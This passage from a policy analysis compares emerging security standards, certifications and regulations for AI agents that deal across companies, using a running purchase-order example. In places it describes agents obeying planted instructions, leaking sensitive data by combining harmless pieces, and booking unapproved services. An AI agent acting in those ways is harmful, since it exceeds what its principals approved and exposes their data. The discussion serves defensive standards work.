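The other paper describes two problems that CoSAI considers unsolved. The first is how to judge reliably what an agent is trying to do when its goals are stated in ordinary language. The second is the "semantic mosaic effect", in which an agent combines harmless pieces of information into something sensitive without setting off leak protection. For example, the carrier's agent might work out the date of the manufacturer's product launch from the weights, addresses and delivery dates of several orders. A drafter can't yet write a good test for this, because each message looks acceptable by itself. A control set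 should list such risks as uncovered rather than include a requirement nobody can check.

The Blueprint Alliance is newer, and its scope is closer to the pump-housing order. Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026) names 12 founding companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Salesforce and CrowdStrike. Their reference architecture, a general design for other companies to adapt, explicitly includes partner-facing agents that work across organisational boundaries. It addresses where a company's agents are, what they can do, what they are doing and how to respond to a threat.

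The architecture also covers what happens when a company blocks an agent by mistake. The company would check the agent again, restore its access in stages and document the decision.

The alliance's six principles would have to be more specific before an assessor could use them. One is that containment should be "instant and reversible", but "instant" needs to be defined as a maximum time. Another is that delegation should be traceable end to end, but in the pump-housing order the end could be the supplier, the carrier or the carrier's subcontractor. SC Media found it unclear how a data-security provider, for example, could implement the principles, which suggests that they don't yet specify who must follow them.

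Agent Baseline, by the software companies Snyk, Docker and Keycard, looks more like a control set, with 35 controls grouped under six outcomes, such as "constrain" and "respond". Even so, Huszcza (2026) of Snyk recalls that when its developers presented it at the Black Hat security conference, one reader told them that it was right but that she still didn't know what to do on Monday.

Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) dates the draft to 30 July and invites comments until the end of September. Agentpedia (2026), which publishes a separate guide to the draft, warned that it was not a standard, had no conformance programme and might renumber its controls before version 1.0. A supplier claiming to meet a particular control would therefore have to cite the exact draft. Docker's request for comments is worth copying because it asked reviewers for evidence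 that a control doesn't work and for cases where a requirement is too burdensome.

Buyers have started writing requirements too. ONUG's *Large Enterprise Requirements to Scale Agentic AI* describes a working group led by IT executives from companies including eBay, Cigna and Bank of America. The group proposes an independent software layer, which it calls an "overlay", to govern how agents communicate, use data and act, including outside the company. This is different from the overlays that NIST is writing. The proposal is also an architecture, but ONUG's members could eventually refuse to buy products that don't fit it.

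Some catalogues cover AI more generally. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, launched its AI Controls Matrix in 2025 with 243 control objectives. A company that already uses such a catalogue would find a short addition on dealings between agents easier to adopt than another complete list.

### Checks inside the agent's software

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, which are points where an agent's software pauses so that other software can check what the agent is about to do. For example, before the buying agent sends an order, a hook could pass it to the manufacturer's policy software, which would reject any order above €5,000. The manufacturer could keep the same policy if it moved the agent to another vendor's platform.

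ACS has a small mandatory core and optional profiles that developers can add, according to Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar, a founding contributor. Fogel dates the first public version, 0.1.0, to 27 May. Hayes (2026) reports in *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure* that Zenity, another security company, did the original work and that ACS came under OWASP in September.

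ACS mainly binds the makers of agent platforms. If they adopted it, companies could enforce many controls more cheaply, and an assessor could submit the same forbidden order to the same hook on any platform. But the supplier would still need its own hooks and policies.

One developer's copy of the Agent Control Standard project page on GitHub lists A2A support only as planned work. It schedules monitoring of A2A clients for version 1 and, for version 3, changes that would let A2A and MCP handle refused or modified actions. The copy may be out of date, so an assessor should rely only on the version that OWASP maintains.

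The name also causes confusion. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, also called ACS, which likewise governs what agents do while they run. A supplier that says its agent "supports ACS" could mean either one.

### A certificate for agents

AIUC-1 differs from these efforts because a company can pass or fail it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. As Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC does the technical testing, while an AIUC-accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report. The company being certified must pass an annual audit, with technical retests every quarter.

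The scheme has more than 50 controls in six domains. Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined the AIUC-1 consortium, goes through them by domain:

| Domain | Requirements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7, all mandatory | Leaks of personal data, and one customer's data reaching another |
| Security | 9 | Attacks on the agent, excessive access and unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful or out-of-scope output, and human review of high-risk output |
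| Reliability | 4, all mandatory | False statements and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 11 | Incident plans, named leads for changes and checks on model providers |
| Society | 2, both mandatory | Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

These add up to 45, but Resilient Cyber also reports 50 or more, so a buyer should ask for the exact list the auditor used. The requirements also vary with what an agent can do. A text-only chatbot has to meet different requirements from an agent that can run code, so two certified agents may have passed different tests.

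Several requirements would help with the pump-housing order. One requires an outside tester to check that the agent uses its tools within defined limits, even under attack, which could catch a sales agent that looks up a rival's prices when a customer asks. But no requirement that Resilient Cyber describes would make the supplier verify the manufacturer's approval before ordering a crane. The closest ones cover due diligence on model providers and monitoring of third parties' access.

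Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data flows. The supplier could certify the chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the sales agent, or certify the sales agent without its connection to carriers. The manufacturer should therefore read the scope of the certificate. It should also ask for results from the latest quarterly retest, as Zeltser recommends, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

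### The agent-specific efforts compared

| Effort | Writers and status | Size | What is mandatory | Who tests it | Agents from other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's papers | Experts from sponsors and partners; published guidance | Nearly 40 threats in the MCP paper | Nothing | Nobody | The identity paper focuses on agents across an enterprise |
| Blueprint Alliance | 12 technology companies; reference architecture | Six principles | Nothing | Members test whether their products work together | In scope, but without specific rules |
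| Agent Baseline | Snyk, Docker and Keycard; draft in July | 35 controls | Nothing, without a conformance programme | Nobody | Written for agents that an enterprise runs |
| OWASP's ACS | Begun by security vendors, now an OWASP project; version 0.1.0 in May | A technical specification, not a list of controls | A small core | No certification scheme | A2A support planned |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC; certification in use | More than 50 controls | All of three domains, and others depending on the agent | AIUC and auditors it accredits | Checks on model providers and third parties' access |

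### Do vendors write rules that suit their products?

Critics have good reason to ask about vendors' commercial interests. When Okta announced its first blueprint in March, it told customers they could implement it with Okta for AI Agents, a product due the next month. That blueprint became the starting point for the alliance's architecture. Docker likewise presented Agent Baseline alongside its own products.

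Okta defends itself by saying that nobody else was taking the initiative. Its field technology chief, Sandeep Kumbhat, told SC Media that the alliance builds nothing proprietary and uses existing protocols to share warnings. But Okta is the only identity provider among the founders, and Microsoft, its biggest competitor in identity services, is absent. Membership alone doesn't show that the alliance's rules are biased, since Microsoft may prefer its own rules.

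It is better to check whether a company could meet a requirement without buying a particular kind of product. The alliance's architecture enforces access policies through gateways, and two of its founders, Databricks and Docker, offer gateways. The manufacturer might enforce its €5,000 limit just as well with a rule in its existing ordering system. It would then fail a control that required a gateway, but pass one that required software outside the model to refuse any order over the limit. A company with a gateway could pass the second control too. Drafters can remove much of the bias by specifying the result and letting the company choose the product.

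The conflict of interest is greater at AIUC, which writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict at every step, and compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

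AIUC's founders reply that they have an incentive to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This argument is reasonable for losses the insurance covers. But if the supplier's agent reveals the manufacturer's launch date, AIUC pays only if the supplier's policy covers the manufacturer's loss. The manufacturer isn't AIUC's customer and may never be able to prove where the leak came from. An insurer's incentive to be strict is therefore weakest for some of the harms that one company's agent causes another company, and a separate body should at least approve the tests for those harms.

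### When overlapping lists cause trouble

Many of the same companies appear in several groups. Docker co-wrote Agent Baseline and helped found the Blueprint Alliance. Google sponsors CoSAI, and Google Cloud and Google-owned Wiz both helped found the alliance.

A lot of the overlap is harmless. If the supplier gives every agent its own identity, it follows the same advice from both CoSAI and the alliance. Different thresholds are also manageable. If one list allows 60 seconds to block an agent and another allows five minutes, the supplier can meet both by blocking the agent within 60 seconds.

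Incompatible formats are a much bigger problem. Suppose one list requires a delivery approval to be sent in an A2A extension, while another requires the carrier to fetch it from the manufacturer's website. A supplier following the first list will send the approval in the extension, but a carrier following the second won't look for it there. The carrier then won't move the housings, even though both companies conform to their lists. Industry groups should therefore agree first on what companies exchange, such as approvals, revocation warnings and the names of agents. They can safely take longer to agree on internal matters, such as how often to review an agent's access.

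AIUC-1 maps its controls to other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10. These mappings help a company reuse its evidence, but they can't make incompatible formats work together.

### Certifying a connection

If the manufacturer and the supplier both had an AIUC-1 certificate, each would know that someone had tested the other's agent, but not whether the supplier recognised the manufacturer's signing keys or understood its spending limits. The order could also fail if the supplier expected revocation warnings at an address that the manufacturer had never configured.

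Testing every pair of companies would be as impractical as exchanging keys pair by pair. A testing body could instead run a reference partner, a standard set of test agents that stand in for the other companies. Each company would then need only one round of tests.

For the supplier, the test agents would play a manufacturer and a carrier, and would sometimes misbehave:

- The manufacturer's agent repeats an order after a dropped connection.
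- It sends an approval that contains a limit the supplier's software doesn't recognise.
- It asks what a rival pays for the same housings.
- The carrier's agent asks for a crane that nobody approved.
- The manufacturer revokes its agent halfway through an order.

The supplier would have to complete the legitimate parts of the order and refuse the rest. A pass would show that each certified company had followed the same rules when dealing with an outsider. Testing one company's agent in isolation can't show this. A pass wouldn't guarantee that two certified companies could work together, since they might have chosen different optional features.

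The founders of the Blueprint Alliance have promised to test whether their products can exchange warnings over open standards, including CAEP, and to publish the results regularly. These tests would cover connections between security products, not between a buyer and a seller, but a testing body could reuse some of the work.

### Is industry faster, and can formal bodies take over later?

Supporters of industry efforts argue that companies can't wait for official standards. Resilient Cyber contrasts the pace of standards bodies with the "venture-capital speed" of the technology. Industry groups have published quickly. Okta's blueprint became a 12-company architecture in about six months, and ACS went from a first public version to an OWASP project in about four.

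Publishing quickly is easier than agreeing on what to require, though. Of the five efforts in the table, only AIUC-1 has a working certification scheme. AIUC could move fast partly because it didn't need its competitors' consent. The alliance needs competing vendors to agree, which may be why it began with principles they could all accept.

Industry controls could later become official ones. OASIS Open says many of its standards have gone on to be formally ratified, but CoSAI's white papers would first have to become specifications with requirements and tests. Many companies would also welcome official involvement. The Technology Policy Institute found that the most common position in comments to NIST was that it should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft both took this view.

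The two approaches are compatible if industry groups test controls and a formal body adopts the ones that work. The groups would need to publish their test results, including failures and false alarms. A record showing that a 60-second limit blocked 3% of honest agents, for example, would be much more useful to NIST than a principle that containment should be instant.

Waiting too long before a handover also makes it harder. Once hundreds of suppliers have paid for a certificate, they will resist any official standard that makes them start again, even if the certificate doesn't cover the connection between companies. A group that intends to hand over its controls should therefore publish them under a licence that lets others reuse and change them, and commit in advance to retiring its own version. ACS is already under the open MIT licence, so a formal body could adapt it without asking the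 vendors that wrote it.

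## Getting standards bodies to agree

An industry group can hand over its controls only if a formal standards body is ready to adopt them. The two most likely candidates are the IETF, which could define what the three companies' agents send each other, and NIST, which could define the controls around those messages. Neither is close to being ready. At the IETF, most people agree that agents need common protocols, but they have argued for a year about what to include. NIST has not yet published a draft of its controls for multi-agent systems.

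### The vote in Vienna

The IETF writes its standards in working groups. Each needs a charter, a short document that sets out what the group will and won't produce. People who want a new group usually make their case in a session at one of the IETF's three meetings a year, and a steering group later decides whether to approve it.

The IETF had already held informal meetings on agent protocols by November 2025. That month, about 125 people attended one in Montreal and roughly as many joined online, according to the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). By January there was a draft charter, which Raggett summarised on a W3C mailing list. It had three deliverables: a framework, a protocol for long-running sessions, and a full protocol for agents to work together, probably based on A2A. The version that reached Vienna on 23 July 2026 covered only the framework and the sessions.

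The IETF lists 368 attendees for the session on this proposal, called agentproto. The chairs asked them eight questions.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
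| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The show of hands wasn't binding, and the IETF's minutes are a draft. A co-chair compiled them with an AI agent, and the speakers' names are provisional.

The answers on the scope and the charter look contradictory. If the same 210 or so people answered both questions, at least 68 of them rejected the charter's scope and then voted to form a group with that charter. They presumably wanted the group and expected to fix the charter later.

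Agreeing on the scope will be hard because its critics wanted different things, and a revised charter could win over some of them and lose others. Stephen Farrell and Brian Trammell thought the scope could be smaller. Pamela Dingle thought the charter might need to add revocation and say more about dealings between domains. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned that voting on whether the scope was correct was different from voting on whether it was complete.

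The last two rows of the table may matter most, because they show that more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the protocols. This may be partly because fewer people answered the implementation question, which the chairs added at the session, and because many IETF regulars don't write software. But the supplier can't take orders over a protocol until someone implements it.

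#### Did the IETF charter the group?

*IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported a week later that agentproto "was chartered with strong consensus". The minutes don't support this. They describe the result as a sense of the room, and the next steps were to create a new mailing list, confirm the consensus there and revise the scope.

It is unclear whether agentproto had a charter by the time the IETF met again in November. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* page had the status "Not chartered yet" in early July, before the session. In October, another group's charter named agentproto as an example of a working group to coordinate with, but that doesn't establish that the steering group had approved agentproto. Press reports calling the group chartered are therefore not enough for a supplier to tell its customers that an IETF standard for agent communication is on the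 way.

### What the participants disagreed about

#### What counts as an agent

Mike Blanche told the Vienna session that the term "agent" was very unclear, and Muhammad Jadoon asked whether the group could define it before defining the problems. The proponents preferred to leave the definition to a later draft.

Two of the standards bodies' own documents already define "AI agent" differently. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) defines it as autonomous, adaptive software that uses AI models to complete a specific task. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) limits the term to applications that use large language models. If the carrier's truck-booking program uses an AI model that only predicts traffic and demand, it could be an agent under the first definition but not the second. If the program uses ordinary rules instead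 of an AI model, it isn't an agent under either definition, but it can still book a crane without anyone's approval.

A control set could avoid the argument over what counts as an agent by covering any program that can place, accept or change an order without a person approving each one. If the controls covered only software described as an agent, a company might escape them by describing its software differently.

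#### Where the trust boundary lies

The proponents wanted a protocol that works across trust boundaries. Eliot Lear wrote in the meeting's chat that he wanted to understand what the trust boundary really is.

Suppose the manufacturer rents its buying agent from a software vendor, and the vendor issues the agent's credentials. The agent then belongs to the vendor's trust domain, though it spends the manufacturer's money. A rule that applies "at the trust boundary" might bind the vendor, the manufacturer or both. Dingle wanted the charter to be more specific than "Internet or intranet". George Fletcher argued that crossing trust domains must be a requirement, and Brian Carpenter pointed out that crossing them makes everything harder.

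#### Whether the work repeats MCP and A2A

The proponents gave the example of a traveller who tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The agent has to pass the cancellation through several companies without disturbing the rest of the trip. In the pump-housing order, the manufacturer might similarly want to cancel the crane but keep the truck. The proponents suggested a session layer below MCP and A2A to keep track of such changes.

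Santosh Pallagatti objected that MCP and A2A already handle sessions and context at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild them on an IETF protocol. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has a context identifier, which agents share when they work towards the same goal. Richard Barnes suggested that this looked like a problem for applications, not protocols.

The objections to a new session layer are strong, but they apply less to Trammell's more modest suggestion that the IETF could define what a context identifier means and A2A could then use that definition. Lotfi and colleagues found the access rules for this identifier ambiguous, so a careful definition would add something A2A lacks. Ted Hardie similarly wanted to describe the work as passing context between parties, so that the developers of MCP and A2A wouldn't see it as a replacement for their protocols. At least one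 person from MCP had already proposed a change to the charter, which suggests some willingness to cooperate.

#### Whether behavioural security belongs

The draft charter put the "behavioral security" of AI agents out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected to a categorical exclusion. She didn't expect a protocol to stop deepfakes, but she wanted it to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse.

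Suresh Krishnan expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is authorised to do and how to communicate that policy. But OAuth can't stop the supplier's sales agent from obeying a planted instruction if the agent already has the authority to carry it out. A protocol can't reliably detect such an instruction, but it could mark which parts of a message came from the carrier and which from the supplier, so that the software around the model could apply different rules to each. This marking is a small enough task for a protocol group to specify, and it wouldn't require anyone to agree on what good behaviour is.

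### Finding agents and connecting them through gateways

Agent discovery has got further than agent communication, mainly because its supporters agreed to do less. Their group, DAWN, also asked for a charter in Vienna and didn't get one that week. In *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, Hayes (2026) counted 12 draft proposals, eight of them from July, and three competing schemes from elsewhere.

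One participant in the IETF's July session on DAWN argued that it should define trust before discovery. That order is logical, since finding a carrier's agent isn't much use if the supplier can't tell whether to trust it. But it would have delayed DAWN's work on discovery until trust, the hardest problem in the field, was solved.

DAWN's supporters instead left trust out of the group's charter. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows that the working group was active and had an approved charter as of 22 October. The group will specify how a client finds basic public information about an agent, such as its address and the protocol it uses. The charter excludes identity management, ways to evaluate trust, and searches across the wider internet. DAWN could therefore help the manufacturer find the sales agent of a supplier it already knows, but it won't help the sales agent pick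 a carrier it has never used.

The steering group also tightened the charter's wording. In the August draft, the working group was only to "consider" protecting the confidentiality and integrity of discovery information. Roman Danyliw blocked the draft and asked whether this meant the working group could ignore those properties, according to the IETF's record of the ballot. The approved charter commits the working group to protecting integrity. It no longer mentions confidentiality, which matters less for public information. The text was approved less than two months after Danyliw's objection, so a formal process can turn a vague aim into a firm one fairly quickly when the question is narrow.

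A third proposal, DMSC, concerns secure collaboration between agents. According to RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (2026), its supporters wanted to describe how to combine existing mechanisms, identify gaps and consider whether the IETF should formally define an agent gateway. The case for a new standard was still at an early stage. The IETF's slides from Vienna include a presentation titled "Why We Need a Gateway".

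### Problems that fall between the groups

In March, four months before Vienna, about 100 people met alongside an IETF meeting to discuss what was missing. Their side session had no power to start a working group. According to the IETF mailing-list summary, they agreed that agents need individual identities, that developers should reuse existing standards as much as possible, and that new work should focus on gaps between domains. They also wanted a guide that matches existing standards to agents.

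The table compares some of the needs they identified with what the IETF had done by the autumn.

| Need identified in March | Position by autumn |
|---|---|
| An identity for each agent | The WIMSE group had adopted a draft |
| Finer control over access | Agentproto's proponents expected OAuth to handle it |
| Security information that survives the move between domains | Part of the agentproto proposal, whose scope the Vienna session rejected |
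| Protection against threats inside messages, such as prompt injection | Agentproto's draft charter excluded behavioural security |

The first two needs are close to what existing groups already do. The other two are new and affect the pump-housing order most. Each group has a good reason to exclude them, because a narrow charter is easier to approve and finish. But if every group excludes them, nobody is responsible for the order as a whole.

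Accountability has the same problem. In Vienna, Naveed Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat a lasting owner for each agent as a requirement or assume that another group was handling it, but the minutes record no answer.

Duplication is probably a smaller problem than it looks. Flanagan found less of it between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect. For example, two IETF groups sound similar but solve different problems. One lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, while the other lets automated visitors prove their identity to websites.

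The March participants also disagreed about whether agents' identities should work like those of ordinary programs. Some thought they should, while others weren't sure or thought it depended on the use. Seven or eight people wanted a separate mailing list for AI security, while about two preferred to add a tag to the existing list. A more serious obstacle, which the participants acknowledged in their summary, is that network experts in general can't do threat modelling. A group of mostly network engineers would therefore need help from people who study attacks on AI systems.

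### What NIST's overlay would add

NIST can publish controls without getting competing companies to agree, but it has also been slow. It released a concept paper for its overlays on 14 August 2025, with separate use cases for single agents and multi-agent systems. On 8 January 2026 it published an outline for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, and invited comments ahead of a first public draft. The next update, on 20 October, renamed the project. As of 2 December, nearly 16 months after the concept paper, the project page listed no draft for multi-agent systems.

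Starting with predictive AI makes sense because it's a simpler case, but the companies with the least existing guidance then have to wait the longest.

Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks that NIST expects each organisation to fill in, and two companies can easily choose incompatible values. An overlay would be useful because it can fill in a blank once for everyone who adopts it. The table gives three examples of how this might work for the pump-housing order.

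| Existing control | What it leaves blank | What an overlay could specify |
|---|---|---|
| IA-9, authenticating services | Which programs to authenticate | Every outside agent that sends an order |
| SI-10, validating input | Which inputs to check | The quantity, price, date and delivery address |
| AU-16, logging across organisations | Which records to coordinate, and how | The order reference, the time and a hash of each message |

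SP 800-53 also has a companion guide that lists what assessors should examine, whom they should interview and what they should test for each control. Someone writing a control set from scratch would have to produce that guidance too.

An overlay has limits, though. If NIST leaves important blanks unfilled to suit more organisations, the manufacturer and supplier could both conform and still disagree. The project also concentrates on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, and an unapproved crane doesn't clearly fall under any of those. Nor can an overlay settle where an approval goes in a message, so the protocol still has to define that.

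#### The renaming

Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) in October, after an executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's AI centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

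Under the new name, NIST's use cases still include ordinary chatbots and predictive models, not only superhuman systems, and NIST left its earlier documents unchanged. The abbreviation "SI" is ambiguous, though, because SP 800-53 already used it for its System and Information Integrity family of controls. A contract that requires "SI controls" could mean either that family or controls for AI, so the manufacturer should cite the publication's number and date.

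#### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, six months after the overlay concept paper. Its wider purpose is to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents and to support research on their security and identity. NIST's design tenets contribute to the identity work. The overlays could turn some of the security research into controls an assessor can check, and agentproto is the sort of industry-led effort the initiative is meant to encourage. However, the initiative cannot make the IETF agree on a charter.

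### ITU, W3C and ISO/IEC

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, held a workshop on agents in 2025 and has since set up a focus group on trust and identity. An ITU focus group can study the problem and write reports, but a separate study group has to turn those into a standard, and the ITU's members have to approve it.

The ITU's work already affects the argument at the IETF. In Vienna, Arnaud Taddei urged agentproto to build on it rather than redefine identity work others were doing. According to Hayes, an early version of DAWN's charter named the ITU's security study group as a body to coordinate with. The approved version refers only to external standards bodies "as necessary".

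The relevant work at the W3C, which sets standards for the web, is in community groups. Anyone can propose one, and it needs only five supporters to start. The AI Agent Protocol group was meeting in late 2025, and that November someone on its mailing list was looking for one more supporter for a new group on the meaning of agents' messages.

The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group has a draft charter that covers identity, delegation, logs and definitions of conformance. The draft comes closer to what the pump-housing order needs than DAWN's charter does. For example, the group could define what "delivery" includes, so that "whatever the delivery needs" could no longer cover a crane. But a community group's reports aren't W3C standards. A formal W3C working group would have to take up the work before it could become a standard.

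ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 ISO and IEC standard on AI terms, already defines an AI agent as, roughly, an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve goals. This definition is broad enough to include a smart thermostat, so it suits a general vocabulary but would be a poor way to decide who has to follow a rule about purchase orders.

ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication. A security standard proposed this month for agents that work across organisations would probably be published in late 2029. It would be influential in many countries, but companies will have connected a lot of agents by then.

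### Should standards bodies wait for working proof?

Farrell told the Vienna session that the group should wait for others to produce a proof of concept and then decide which gaps to fill. A recent change to MCP supports him. During the same session, Maxwell Gerber warned that the next version of MCP would remove sessions from the protocol, and that version came out five days later. An IETF standard built on MCP's sessions would have been out of date before anyone could use it.

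Waiting also avoids writing documents that nobody uses. Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that companies had arguably never deployed. Grace Rachmany suggested that apparent fragmentation may be useful experimentation. If five companies try five ways of passing on an approval, they may learn which works before a committee has to choose.

But customers come to depend on the experiments. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of moving messages, and developers writing custom code for each pair they want to connect. The Personal Agent Protocol already has OpenAI, Visa and 33 others as design partners, according to PYMNTS. Once thousands of businesses have built on such a scheme, they will be reluctant to change it, even if it lacks something that a chain of three companies needs.

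The IETF's rules allow it to publish a Proposed Standard, the first of its two levels of standard, without waiting for a working implementation. But Farrell's caution is justified for complicated authorisation information, because a mistake could let an attacker spend someone else's money.

The better course is to separate rules about results from rules about formats. "The carrier must refuse any charge that the manufacturer didn't approve" makes sense whichever protocol is adopted. So does "the supplier must stop taking an agent's orders within 60 seconds of a revocation". NIST could publish rules like these now, with a date for reviewing the figures. If 60 seconds proved too slow, the supplier could probably shorten the delay by changing a setting.

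A format is much harder to change. If the companies moved the delivery approval from an A2A extension to a signed header, all three would have to rewrite software and test it together. The IETF should therefore see at least two independently written systems exchange an approval, and refuse a forged one, before it settles the format. It could set a deadline for that trial to avoid delaying the standard indefinitely.

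Some dealings between agents may have to wait longer. Cullen Jennings, who supported doing the work at the IETF, thought some uses might not be solvable with reasonable security today. A minimum rule could cover those too, by requiring a person to approve the order until someone shows that an agent can place it safely.

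## Making controls binding through law, procurement and contracts

NIST could publish a rule that suppliers must stop taking an agent's orders within 60 seconds of a revocation, but the supplier of the pump housings could ignore it. A voluntary rule becomes compulsory only when someone attaches a consequence to breaking it, and there are four common ways to do this.

| Route | How it works | Who enforces it | Against whom |
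|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A law requires the controls, or accepts a standard as evidence that a company has met a legal duty | Regulators and courts | Every company the law covers |
| Government purchasing | An agency makes the controls a term of its contracts | The agency, and the courts if a contractor lies | Companies that sell to the government |
| Private contract | A customer or partner makes the controls a term of the deal | The other party, by suing or leaving | Companies that signed |
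| Insurance | An insurer makes cover depend on the controls | The insurer, by refusing cover or a claim | Its own policyholders |

If a stranger's agent attacks the manufacturer, the manufacturer has no contract to enforce and no influence over the stranger's insurer, so it has to rely on the law. But according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), no major jurisdiction had passed legislation directly addressing liability for agents' autonomous actions by mid-2026. Older rules on negligence, product liability and contracts apply only by analogy, with inconsistent results.

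### The EU AI Act and the pump-housing order

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Suppose the manufacturer and the carrier rent their agents from software vendors, while the supplier builds its own agent on an AI developer's model.

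| Agent | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | The manufacturer's vendor | Manufacturer |
| Sales agent | Supplier | Supplier |
| Carrier's agent | The carrier's vendor | Carrier |

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a company builds its own agent on another firm's model. The EU AI Act handles this case better than the paper suggests, because the company can be both the provider and the deployer of the agent. The firm that developed the model has separate duties as the model's provider.

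A bigger problem is that the Act gives the manufacturer no role in relation to the sales agent. It also gives duties to importers and distributors, but not to a company whose agent trades with someone else's. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2026 amendment that requires more information sharing when a company repurposes an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. That company becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must usually give it technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. This information does not go to the company's trading partners.

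#### Which duties apply, and when

The Act's cybersecurity requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is part of certain regulated products. The list includes workforce management, so a carrier's agent that assigns drivers according to their past performance could be high-risk. An agent that only buys pump housings or books cranes wouldn't be, however much it spent, because those uses aren't listed.

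The manufacturer's choice of software could also affect whether it is using a high-risk system. Draft Commission guidelines from May, summarised by Gardhouse and colleagues, classify a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A manufacturer that orders parts through a general office assistant might therefore be covered, while a competitor with a specialised buying agent might not be.

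The table uses the current dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Duty | Applies from | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | May make the underlying models safer |
| Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covers a sales agent that writes to the purchasing manager, but not one that deals only with the buying agent |
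| High-risk systems with listed uses must meet cybersecurity requirements | 2 December 2027 | Could cover the carrier's agent if it also manages drivers |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts, must meet the same requirements | 2 August 2028 | None |

The disclosure duty helps with a problem at the start of the order, when a supplier has an agent use an employee's email address without saying so. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*.

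Companies that launch a high-risk agent before the relevant date in 2027 or 2028 generally don't have to meet the new requirements unless they significantly change its design afterwards.

For agents that the requirements do cover, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers must enforce access restrictions outside the model, and that an agent must not exceed the access rights of whoever makes the request. This would stop the sales agent from telling the buying agent what a rival pays. However, this is an interpretation of the Act's broad wording, and a court might disagree.

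Even a sales agent classed as high-risk could comply with the Act without recognising the manufacturer's signing keys or acting on the manufacturer's revocation warnings within a fixed time. The Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and being billed €3,000 for an unwanted crane doesn't obviously threaten any of them.

### The European standards behind the Act

Harmonised standards are voluntary but can gain legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, publish a harmonised standard for the AI Act, the Commission checks it against the Act and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can comply in another way, but must show that its method meets those requirements.

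The first AI Act standard to reach this stage, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It is planned for publication on 12 January 2027, and the Commission would then have to decide whether to cite it.

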